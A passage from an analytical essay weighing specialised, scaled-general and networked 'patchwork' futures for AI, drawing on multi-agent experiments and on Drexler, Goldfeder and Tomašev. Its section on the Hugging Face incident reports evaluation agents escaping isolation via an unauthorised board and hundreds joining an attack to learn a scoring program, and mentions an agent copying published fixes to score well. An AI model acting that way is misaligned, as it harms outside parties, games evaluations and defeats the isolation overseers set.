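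The financial result passes the equal-resources test, since the group had the same prompts, tools and computation as the single agent. But the result is a higher average, and we can't tell from an average whether any question was beyond the single agent even with repeated attempts. The general rules are also less certain than the experimental results. The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance on data it was not fitted to. It picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, which is useful, but how useful depends on how often always choosing the most common winner would be right.

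Adding agents to a group also increases the communication needed to coordinate them, a problem Frederick Brooks described for software teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five agents have 10 channels to maintain and fifty have 1,225. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) adds that larger groups also disappoint because the agents produce redundant work and are not different enough from each other. Copies of one model may make the same mistake, and a vote among them would then repeat it.

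*CooperBench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and SAP, tested teamwork directly by giving two agents different features to add to the same real codebase. In each of more than 600 tasks, the features were compatible but could conflict if the agents did not coordinate. On average, pairs had success rates about 30% lower than a single agent doing both jobs. The agents' messages were often vague, late or wrong. Even when the messages were good, agents broke agreements or made wrong assumptions about what their partner would do.

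A single agent in this experiment has all the relevant information, while the members of a pair have to tell each other what they know. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost when knowledge is divided. In a future made of many specialised services, the same loss would occur wherever those services have to work together. The researchers occasionally saw pairs divide roles, split up the files or negotiate, so present models have these abilities, but they did not use them reliably.

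### Conventions and information that belong to a group

A group can have properties that none of its members has, even if it is no more capable than they are. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli demonstrated this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). In each round, two agents from a larger population picked a name from a short list without seeing each other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

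At first the agents' choices rarely matched. After enough rounds, nearly all the agents used the same name, although nobody had proposed it to everyone and no agent could see it spreading. A small group that always used a different name could convert the rest once the group was large enough.

The equal-resources test hardly applies here, because a convention by definition needs at least two parties. A second, more informative result is that agents that showed no preference between names when tested individually could still form populations that settled on one name much more often than another. The bias arose from how the agents reacted to successes and failures with their partners, so tests of a single agent's first choice would have missed it. Anyone who tests a model only by itself and then approves it for use in large numbers is assuming that no such effects will occur.

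Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to measure when a collection of agents becomes more than a collection. The measure relies on synergy, which is information that several sources provide together and none provides separately. Suppose that two agents each toss a fair coin, and someone wants to know whether the results match. Each result alone provides no information about this, but together they settle it:

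I(X₁; Y) = 0, I(X₂; Y) = 0, I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit.

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two results, Y is whether they match, and I is how much information one quantity gives about another. Riedl applied the same idea to behaviour over time, asking whether the joint state of several agents predicts what the group does next better than their separate states do.

In the experiment, each agent guessed a number, and the group tried to make the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to each other, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent responds to "too high" by lowering its guess a lot, the total falls below the target, so the agents do better if they respond differently from one another.

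Riedl found that prompts measurably affected whether a group of agents acted as a unit. Groups with plain instructions showed synergy over time but little useful coordination. When he gave each agent a persona, the agents developed stable differences in behaviour. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses complemented each other in a way that served the common goal.

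Synergy is different from superior ability. The group holds information that no member has, but a single agent with that information and control over all the numbers would solve the problem more easily. It could find a target between 1 and 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Findings of synergy show that a group can have an organisation of its own, but leave open whether that organisation lets it do anything new.

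### A theory of how agents could take up roles

In Riedl's work, the experimenter assigned the personas. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, offers a mathematical theory of how roles could form without anyone assigning them. The simulations in the paper use simple artificial agents, not language models.

The agents meet in pairs and choose either "Go" or "Defer", like two drivers at a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, that agent gets 6 and the other gets 2. Without any way to tell who should go first, the stable strategy is for both to choose at random, which gives each an average of 2.5. They would get more if both deferred, but then either could gain by switching to "Go". If some signal assigns them opposite roles, they average 4 each.

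In the theory, the signal comes from each agent's lasting identity, a fading record of how it has acted before. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of the difference between their records. The agent with the stronger record of going goes again, and the other defers. The outcome then enters both records, which makes the difference easier to read next time. A chance difference can therefore grow into a stable division between leaders and followers.

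Whether it grows depends on the loop gain, Λ. While the difference x between agents is small, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = γ(Λ − 1)x,

where γ is the rate at which the record fades. If Λ is below 1, differences die out and the agents remain interchangeable. If it is above 1, they grow, and roles appear. Λ increases when identities last longer, when agents can process more observations, when the signal is clearer and when the rules that link identity to action are stronger. For an agent that averages T readings with noise σ, its sensitivity to the difference is √(2T/π)/σ, so it doubles if the agent takes four times as many readings or if the noise halves.

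The loop gain gives a precise reason why a group might change abruptly even though its members improve gradually. When there are many kinds of situation, roles can appear in a series of steps. Depending on the mix of situations, the steps may come slowly enough for an operator to notice, or in an avalanche with no warning. Puelma Touzel proposes watching how the agents' identities vary together before roles exist, because the pattern should show which kind of change is coming. An operator could also make the signal noisier to keep Λ below 1.

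The game is designed to reward opposite roles, so it cannot show that real tasks do. An outside referee who tossed a coin before each meeting would produce the same average payoff of 4, so the population's only gain is that it does not need a referee. Puelma Touzel suggests that the mechanism could underlie the hypothesis that general capability first appears in a network of limited agents. For now, he presents populations of AI agents as a promising place to build and measure such loops. The theory would be much better supported if real agents divided into roles at the threshold it predicts.

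### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of coordination among agents outside a designed study was an accident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, disclosed that its systems had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their computer security skills.

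METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated separately and reported on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers.

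The evaluation was meant to keep the agents apart, so their coordination was not designed. That alone does not make the attack a new ability of the group, because single agents could have had both the skill and the aim. Claude Mythos Preview, another company's model, had already managed multi-stage attacks in controlled tests. A single coding agent in Dan and colleagues' audit had copied published repairs, so an agent can look for a route to a high score outside the intended task without working in a group.

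Rare behaviour also becomes likely in a large group of agents, even without cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a thousand would start such an attack by itself. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. A developer who had tested the agent 100 times beforehand would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no attack.

At that rate, however, isolated agents would produce about one attacker, not 700. The agents may have had so much in common, including their training and their task, that most would have attacked on their own, in which case the board added little to the number of participants. Or a few may have started and the others joined after reading their messages, in which case the board made a rare act common, which is a change at the level of the group.

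The totals don't show which explanation is right. About 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack, so access alone was not enough to make an agent join. The order of events would be better evidence. If the messages spread the behaviour, agents should have joined mainly after reading about it, and those that read more should have joined more often. If shared training was the cause, agents should have started at similar points in their work whether or not they had read the messages.

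The board is the clearest candidate for something new. It lets each agent use what any of the others has found. It also avoids much of the communication work that Brooks described. Direct contact among 1,200 agents would involve 719,400 pairs, but with a board each agent needs only one connection. The agents exchanged an average of about 58 messages and files each, so a discovery could reach hundreds of others without anyone organising a meeting.

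This may help explain why so many agents could act together when two coding assistants often cannot. Finding out how an unfamiliar system works is a search, so it does little harm if most attempts fail or repeat each other, because one discovery is enough. Kim and colleagues found that direct communication helped somewhat with web browsing, which also involves exploring many paths at once. Two agents editing the same code have to make every part fit, so a single misunderstanding can spoil the result. Known incidents are also a biased sample, because groups of agents that try to cooperate and achieve nothing rarely become news.

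It is still unclear whether the incident passes the equal-resources test, because one agent with the combined computation of all 1,200, and with everything they had discovered, might have done as well or better. Investigators could find out by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy with imitation targets, running the same agents with and without the board, and then running one agent with the whole group's budget. If a larger share of the agents took part when they had the board, that would show that the behaviour had spread through it. The result would show a group ability only if the single agent could not match it.

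## What the evidence implies for a specialised or a general future

Test scores, training experiments and trials with groups of agents show what present systems do. A forecast also needs assumptions about what advanced AI will cost, what buyers will want and what companies will choose to build, and people who argue from the evidence often leave these out. Stating every assumption in an argument makes it easier to see which ones the evidence is relevant to.

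### Bounded services that cover every task

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against the then-common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself to become more capable and pursues open-ended goals in the world. He calls this an AGI agent, a narrower idea than AI that can do any cognitive task. His case for services has four premises.

1. AI development produces services, each of which does a bounded task.

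Drexler's examples include translation, speech recognition, internet search, and the planning and perception that parts of a self-driving car provide to one another. "Bounded" describes the task, not the knowledge behind it. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics and still only turn one text into another.

Critics of Drexler's model reply that the word "service" is too loose. It covers everything from an image classifier to a strategic planner, and the planner is hard to tell apart from the agent he wants to exclude. A defender can answer that a service is bounded by its task and budget. Repairing the calendar program ends when the tests pass, however much else the language model knows. That answer works for repairs but works badly for a request such as "run this company". The premise is compatible with today's language models only because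 it leaves open how broad a system's abilities will be.

2. Services can expand to cover any task, because developing new services is itself a service.

If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate the tasks that make up AI research. Drexler's examples include interpreting a request, proposing a design, testing the result and upgrading it after use. Once machines do these tasks, they respond to a request for unfamiliar work by developing a new service. Drexler equates this open-ended ability with general intelligence, and says that "comprehensive" in the name of his model, comprehensive AI services, means the same as "general" in AGI.

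The main difficulty is combining the services. Choosing the right ones for a new task and fitting them together takes a broad understanding of the world. Critics argue that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with a unified system. A coordinator with a broad enough understanding to combine services well might itself be a general agent.

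Drexler's defenders answer that coordination can also be split up, with one service proposing plans, another criticising them and a third checking costs. Whether this works depends on how easily the task divides. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, groups of agents did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at planning. Splitting up coordination is therefore plausible for tasks that divide easily, but unproven for others.

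3. Services can provide whatever is valuable about a single general agent.

Drexler argues that it makes no difference to people paying for a spacecraft design or medical care whether an AGI agent provides it. He adds that any technology that could build a self-improving agent could more easily speed up ordinary AI development, and that developers would then have separate parts to test, compare and replace.

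Some buyers may want an agent that, unlike a bounded service, can work without a specified task. For example, its owner could tell it to earn money by any legal means. The head of a company may have to deal with a hurricane, a new market and a hostile government in the same month, and nobody can list such tasks beforehand. A unified agent might also react faster in a conflict because it doesn't have to pass decisions between parts.

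Critics also point out that human intelligence, the only general intelligence we know, belongs to individuals with open-ended goals. Drexler thinks this is the wrong comparison, because human minds evolved while technology comes from research and development, and engineers usually build complex systems from components. Neither comparison is strong evidence, since evolution did not select organisms for being useful to customers and no earlier technology could do every human task.

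4. If services are enough, there is little reason to build an AGI agent.

Even if this is true, somebody may still build one. Drexler expects somebody will, unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to achieve AGI. He also sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. His conclusion is mainly about value and safety, and partly advice. Critics go further and expect unified agents to overtake services eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient internal organisation and pursue their own improvement harder. None of the experiments on present models tests this.

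### Finite resources and the advantage of focus

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the limits on what any system can learn. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long criticised the idea of general intelligence, co-wrote the paper. Its argument also has four premises.

1. People, the usual model of general intelligence, are themselves specialised.

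Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people are bad at chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily, so they argue that he seems good only compared with other people. In their view, evolution adapted us to a narrow range of tasks, and we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected when LeCun made this case in public. According to The Decoder, he said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that the human brain and the large models behind current AI both approximate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Given enough time, memory and data, he said, they could in principle learn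 anything computable.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is right, and being able to compute anything in principle is a weak test of generality, since a very simple computer with unlimited memory passes it without learning anything by itself. But the fraction of all possible problems is also a poor measure, because almost none of those problems matter to anyone. A more useful measure is how quickly a system learns the jobs people have, and by that measure humans are unusually broad.

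2. No learning method is best at every problem, so a fully general system is not feasible.

This premise relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. A small example shows how they work for learning. Suppose that each of four pictures has the label 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first three labels and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 ways to label the pictures. Whatever the first three labels are, exactly two of the 16 fit them, one with a 0 in the last place and one with a 1. If all 16 are equally likely, then for every learner A,

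average accuracy of A on the fourth label = 1/2.

An ingenious learner does no better than one that tosses a coin. It can gain on some labellings only by losing on others.

Now suppose that only four labellings occur: 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010. The first three labels determine the fourth, so a learner that looks for repetition and alternation is always right. It handles both kinds of problem without getting worse at either. The theorem still holds, but the 12 labellings on which this learner would do badly never occur.

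Language, software, law and chemistry are full of regularities, many of them shared. The theorem assumes that a patternless problem is as likely as an orderly one, so we can't use it to judge whether one system can be good at all four. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly calls such theorems uninteresting, because we need intelligences that do well in most environments, not all. But nearly all mathematically possible environments are patternless and no learner does well in them, so even "most" is too high a standard. A useful system only has to do well in the small, orderly share that people encounter.

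The same essay raises a better-founded concern, that a stronger restriction might make it hard to generalise even across useful problems. If true, this would support specialisation, but it would need its own proof or evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite results showing that planning can be intractable in the worst case, but they accept that it is often possible in practice. A general planner can exploit a particular problem's structure just as a specialised one can, provided it recognises that structure.

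3. Resources are finite, so a system does better at a task if it concentrates on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues reason that if a system spreads finite energy over an infinite number of tasks, the share for each approaches zero. The calculation assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to another. Suppose instead that a developer has a total training budget B for K tasks, and that a fraction t of the effort spent on any one task also helps each of the others. As a rough approximation, the useful effort behind each task is

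separate systems: B/K

one shared system: (B/K) × (1 + t(K − 1)).

Suppose a total effort B is divided equally among ten tasks, and in a shared system each unit of effort on one task is worth t units to every other task. If t is 0.25, each separate system gets 0.1B, while the shared system gets the equivalent of 0.325B for every task. As the number of tasks grows, the useful effort per task approaches tB in the shared system and zero in the separate ones, so the shared system makes better use of finite resources. But if the tasks interfere with one another and t is −0.05, the shared system gets only 0.055B per task, and separate systems do better.

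The premise therefore depends on transfer, which was mostly positive but very uneven in experiments on small models. The premise holds best when one task matters enough to receive the whole budget. A system that spends all of B on protein structures gives that task more than the 0.325B the task gets in the shared system. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their example, which suits their case well because a model learns little from web text about how proteins fold.

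They allow one exception, for a broad system with specialised parts, which might match a specialist. Their example is mixture-of-experts models, but these are weaker support than they seem, because the "experts" mostly do not specialise by subject. The exception also weakens their case considerably. If a single model can fold proteins and plan the movements for folding laundry by using different parts of itself, then finite resources do not require separate systems.

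4. Competition will eliminate systems that are less well suited to their task.

Markets remove products that cost too much or fail too often, but that doesn't rule out specialised products made from general systems. Buyers compare the alternatives on offer, and these include a general model with some extra training in the buyer's field.

The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is itself very broad. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it learns, and they expect the learning to rest on generic knowledge that serves many tasks. Many people would call this system general, but they reserve that word for a system that can do everything. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "general" describes the system that learns or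 the system that then performs the task. A broad learner that produces specialised systems fits their proposal. It also fits the view of Drexler, who separates the system that develops a service from the service itself.

### General ability from scale

Those who expect general ability to come from scale need three premises.

1. General methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a field.

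In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew this lesson from 70 years of AI research. Most researchers worked as if the available computation were fixed, which would make building in human expertise one of the few ways to improve performance. But computation kept getting exponentially cheaper, and simple methods that could use more of it overtook the handcrafted ones. The same happened with OpenAI's programming systems when o3 learned in training a version of a technique that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

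The bitter lesson is about general methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. In 2017, DeepMind used one procedure to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson for this reason. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but still expect the system to perform better if it works only on proteins. The lesson is well supported, but by itself it doesn't favour one broad system over many narrow ones.

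2. Larger training runs improve many abilities together.

The strong general factor in models' test scores fits this premise, and so does the improvement of single models in many fields at once. But Epoch AI points out that companies with larger budgets could be paying for each ability separately. Du and colleagues' experiments give better evidence about the cause because they kept the training data fixed. Scores on all 12 tests eventually rose as the loss fell, though the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters.

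Another objection is that scaling language models will stop short of human-level ability. Fortune (2026) reported from the January meeting in Davos that Hassabis and LeCun, who disagree about the word "general", both said that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. Both men know the field well, but these were forecasts, and eight months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That score does not refute them, because a system can learn new games quickly and still lack other abilities. If they are right, the premise would fail for language models but might still hold for AI as a whole, because general ability could come from scaling some other kind of model.

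3. One base model can serve many uses at little extra cost.

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, and it hardly considers this possibility. Many readers took him to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task and automate the economy gradually, starting with the cheapest jobs. Foundation models change the costs of automation because developers train them once on broad data and then adapt them.

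Suppose automating any single task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. Now suppose a foundation model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Little automation happens until the foundation model exists, and then many tasks become cheap to automate at nearly the same time.

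These figures are invented, and the outcome depends heavily on how the cost is split between the shared model and the adaptations. If the shared model costs $700 billion and each adaptation $300 billion, ten tasks cost $3.7 trillion. Automation then proceeds one field at a time again, although sharing is still much cheaper than building a new model for each task. Andrew Ng's account of present practice, in which developers find or generate data field by field, suggests that adaptation is a substantial cost. Nobody has published figures showing what share of a leading model's budget benefits every field.

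The revision affects who can develop AI and how faults spread, as well as the speed of automation. A very high fixed cost leaves room for only a few companies at the frontier, whereas Drexler's model is compatible with either concentrated or distributed development. If most services derive from a handful of base models, a fault in one of those models can appear in services across the economy. Specialisation would still continue, because large models are expensive to run. A developer might use the full model for a job like managing a company and compress it for translation, where a much smaller model does well enough.

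Drexler returned to his report after GPT-4 appeared. He still thought its abstract model fitted events well, but acknowledged that language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, and now saw that one general technology could provide many services. In his view, this supports his model because a general system is easier to adapt to a focused role.

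He conceded more on two other points. He had argued that combining broad abilities in a single agent would add complexity for no benefit, and he accepted that language models had seriously, though not fatally, weakened this argument. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. His remaining claim is that developers can use general models in bounded roles, and that doing so would be safer. This is reasonable, but it no longer implies that the models themselves will be narrow.

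### General ability from integration

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, spread across a network of agents that are each less than general. The idea depends on four premises, and the paper presents it as a possibility that safety research has neglected, not as a firm prediction.

1. No single model has the full range of human abilities.

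Tomašev and colleagues describe the skills of present models as patchy, with expert reasoning on hard problems and embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. The uneven profiles of recent models show that this is still true. They also wrote that most models could not manage software tasks that take a skilled person three hours or more, but that example has dated quickly. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at 16 hours or more. If single models keep improving at this rate, there may be fewer gaps left for a network to fill.

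2. Agents with different skills can do together what none of them can do alone.

The main example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends in the figures. Agent A then writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues say that the group is capable of financial analysis, although no individual agent is.

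In this example, the agents differ mainly in their tools. If agent A had the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter, it might well write the report alone, as many single agents with a good harness now can. The example therefore does not show that the group can do something a single agent with the same resources cannot. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence for this kind of work, because their groups beat a single agent at financial analysis with the same tools and total computation.

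But equal resources may not be available outside the laboratory. One bank will not give another bank's agent access to its customer records, and a company may let an outside agent query its database but not copy the data. No single agent then has all the tools and information, so the network can do something that no member is permitted to do alone. This makes the premise more plausible, but the ability then depends partly on who owns the data and who may use it, and a strong enough model with full access could do the same work without the group.

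3. Cheap specialised agents will do most of the work.

The argument by Tomašev and colleagues depends mostly on an economic premise. They reason that a leading model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if leading models become much cheaper, they expect custom models to cost slightly less. Demand would then support many specialised models, along with software that sends each task to the right one.

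A slightly lower price may not be enough, because someone has to pay for building the specialist. Let F be the cost of its data, training, testing and connection to other systems, and let c_g and c_s be the costs of one task on the general and the specialised model. The specialist saves money only if the number of tasks n is large enough:

n > F / (c_g − c_s).

If F is $200,000 and a specialist cuts the cost of reading a document from 5 cents to 1 cent, it pays for itself after 5 million documents. If the general model's price then drops to 2 cents, the break-even point rises to 20 million. The developer may also have to repeat some of the work whenever a better base model comes out. High-volume routine jobs will easily reach the break-even point, but much of the work a general model is supposed to cover consists of jobs too rare to reach it. A plausible network therefore has many cheap specialists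 for common work and a few expensive general models for everything else.

4. The network will connect widely enough for general ability to appear there first.

Agents need shared rules for finding one another and handing over work. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent are two existing standards. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards could matter as much as progress in the agents' skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse. They compare this with electricity and information technology, where businesses first had to spend heavily on reorganising and measured productivity fell before it rose. If the cost of connecting agents falls close to zero, the network could become dense very quickly. A better coordinating agent might also make the change sudden by finding combinations of existing agents and tools that others had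 missed.

Even then, coming first is a demanding requirement, because the network has to reach general ability before any single model does. However, the network would contain the best single models and improve with them. A small remaining gap in the best model may be enough for the network to come first, if another agent can fill that gap.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs by which people could recognise a patchwork AGI:

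- Groups of agents regularly solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.
- The most capable groups manage increasingly complex tasks.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate.
- Stable clusters of agents form and exchange a great deal of information.

A group's regular success at tasks that no member could do alone is the most direct sign of a patchwork AGI, but only if the best member is tested with the same tools, information and computation as the group. Otherwise the four agents with the financial report would already count as evidence. Dense clusters of agents are easier to detect, but it is harder to tell what they show. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and it is still unknown whether one agent with the whole group's budget could have done the same. Networks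 that include human helpers are also harder to classify. Tomašev and colleagues would still accept a network that hires people for narrow or physical tasks as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

### Whether the patchwork is a third future

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge Drexler's model as a precedent, and the two accounts describe nearly the same abilities. In both, limited systems pass tasks to one another and together can do almost anything.

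The two pictures differ in who designs the whole system. Drexler mostly describes developers who assemble components for a purpose and can inspect how they fit together, although he warns that linked services might show agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about networks that nobody assembles, where agents belonging to different owners trade skills and the resulting general ability may go unnoticed for a while. This difference matters a great deal for testing and responsibility. It matters less for predicting what advanced AI will be able to do, because the patchwork, viewed as a whole system, is Drexler's future with less supervision.

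It is also unclear whether the members of such a network would be specialists at all. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents may be copies of one base model, which would help them coordinate. But their economic premise relies on many different models. Agents can differ in several ways, and some of these involve no difference in ability:

| How the agents differ | Example | Specialised in ability? |
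|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | One copy writes the repair and another reviews it | No, since either copy could do either job |
| Tools or access | One copy can search and another can run code | No, although only one can do each job at the moment |
| Further training | Two versions of one base model, tuned for law and for programming | Yes, to the extent that each is better in its own field |
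| Separate training | A language model and a protein-structure predictor | Yes |

Swapping two agents' instructions, tools and access would tell these cases apart. If the group does equally well after the swap, the agents had specialised roles but not specialised abilities. If it does worse, the agents differed in ability. The first two rows describe one general system doing several jobs, which is closer to general ability from scale than to a population of specialists.

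Copies also share weaknesses. Suppose three agents check a repair and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, all three overlook only one fault in a thousand. If they are copies with identical blind spots, all three overlook one in ten, and the second and third checks add nothing. Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes because their prompts and random choices differ. A network that gets its breadth from copies would therefore be less robust than one with the same number of independent agents.

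### The same findings under each future

The table compares what one would expect to observe if AI were heading towards separately specialised systems, general single models or general networks.

| Observation | Specialised systems | General ability from scale | General ability from integration | Result so far, and what else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on many different tests | Correlations weaken as developers concentrate on different fields | Correlations stay strong, even on unfamiliar tests | Single-model scores matter less than group scores | Correlations are strong, but developers may be improving each field separately |
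| Training on one field | Gains stay within the field | Other fields improve as well | Other fields benefit when agents share work | Transfer is real but uneven, and some of it may be skill left over from pretraining |
| Specialists against later general models | Specialists keep their lead | General models overtake them | Mixed teams beat both | General models overtook specialists in finance and in contests, but they were newer and often had more computation |
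| Parts inside a model | Parts can work separately | Parts share information and depend on one another | No clear prediction | Models show both division and sharing, and the division may only prevent interference |
| Larger models | New skills appear only where developers train them | New skills appear without special training | New skills appear when agents connect | Some skills have thresholds, but scoring rules, luck and undisclosed training data can produce similar patterns |
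| Groups with the same resources as one agent | Differently trained members are best at their own jobs | One strong agent does as well as the group | The group does tasks that no single agent can | Groups help with some divisible tasks and hurt with planning, and higher averages do not prove a new ability |
| An entirely new kind of task | Someone builds and trains a new component | An existing model learns it from instructions or brief practice | Existing agents combine in a new way | Scores on unfamiliar games rose fast, but developers may have trained models on similar games |

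Most of these observations fit more than one future. For instance, one would expect strong correlations between test scores from a single general model, but also from a thousand separate services built on the same few base models. Separate neurons for grammar and physics would also fit both cases. The rows on equal resources and on new tasks best distinguish between the futures, because they show whether breadth comes from one model, from a combination or from fresh work on each task. Good evidence is also scarcest for these rows, because the experiments need control over computation, access and training history.

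The row on overtaking is ambiguous for another reason. If developers tune each new general model for the old specialist's field, the leading product in that field would be a specialised model whose ability came from a general one, and it could be read as evidence for either future.

### What is possible, what pays and what developers choose

All four arguments tend to move from "engineers could build this" to "the world will look like this". At least four questions need answers before the second statement follows from the first, and the calendar program shows how those answers can differ.

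Technical possibility is the easiest question to settle in this case. A general model can repair the bug, and a smaller model with enough practice at bug fixing probably could too. The same holds for many other jobs, so evidence that one kind of system can do the work rarely shows that the other kind cannot. Showing a real limit would take stronger evidence, such as a task where broad training always interferes with performance, or one that no combination of bounded services can do. Neither Drexler nor Goldfeder and colleagues show such a limit for ordinary useful work.

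The high cost of training favours one model with many uses, because the uses share the expense. The cost of running a model favours smaller systems for frequent work. As both costs fall, the balance between general and specialised models can shift without any discovery about intelligence. Cheap training would make it practical to build a separate model for the calendar company, but there would be no point in building one if a general model were cheap enough to run.

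Demand for specialised or general systems depends on what buyers want besides a correct result. A hospital may prefer a narrow product because it can test the product thoroughly and knows who is responsible when it fails. A small business may want one assistant that can manage the calendar, answer complaints and do the accounts. Some owners will want an agent that looks for profitable work by itself. Drexler argues persuasively that most buyers care about results, but they also pay for convenience, and a system is more convenient when it needs fewer instructions.

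Developers' choices are the hardest to predict from experiments on models. A company may pursue AGI because its founders set out to build it, even if a set of specialised services would earn as much. It may also keep systems separate for safety, for example by giving a code-repair agent access to only one codebase and no memory of other jobs. Those systems would be specialised by policy, whatever the underlying model could do. Developers' choices also affect the evidence, because correlations between test scores partly reflect what developers have decided to build.
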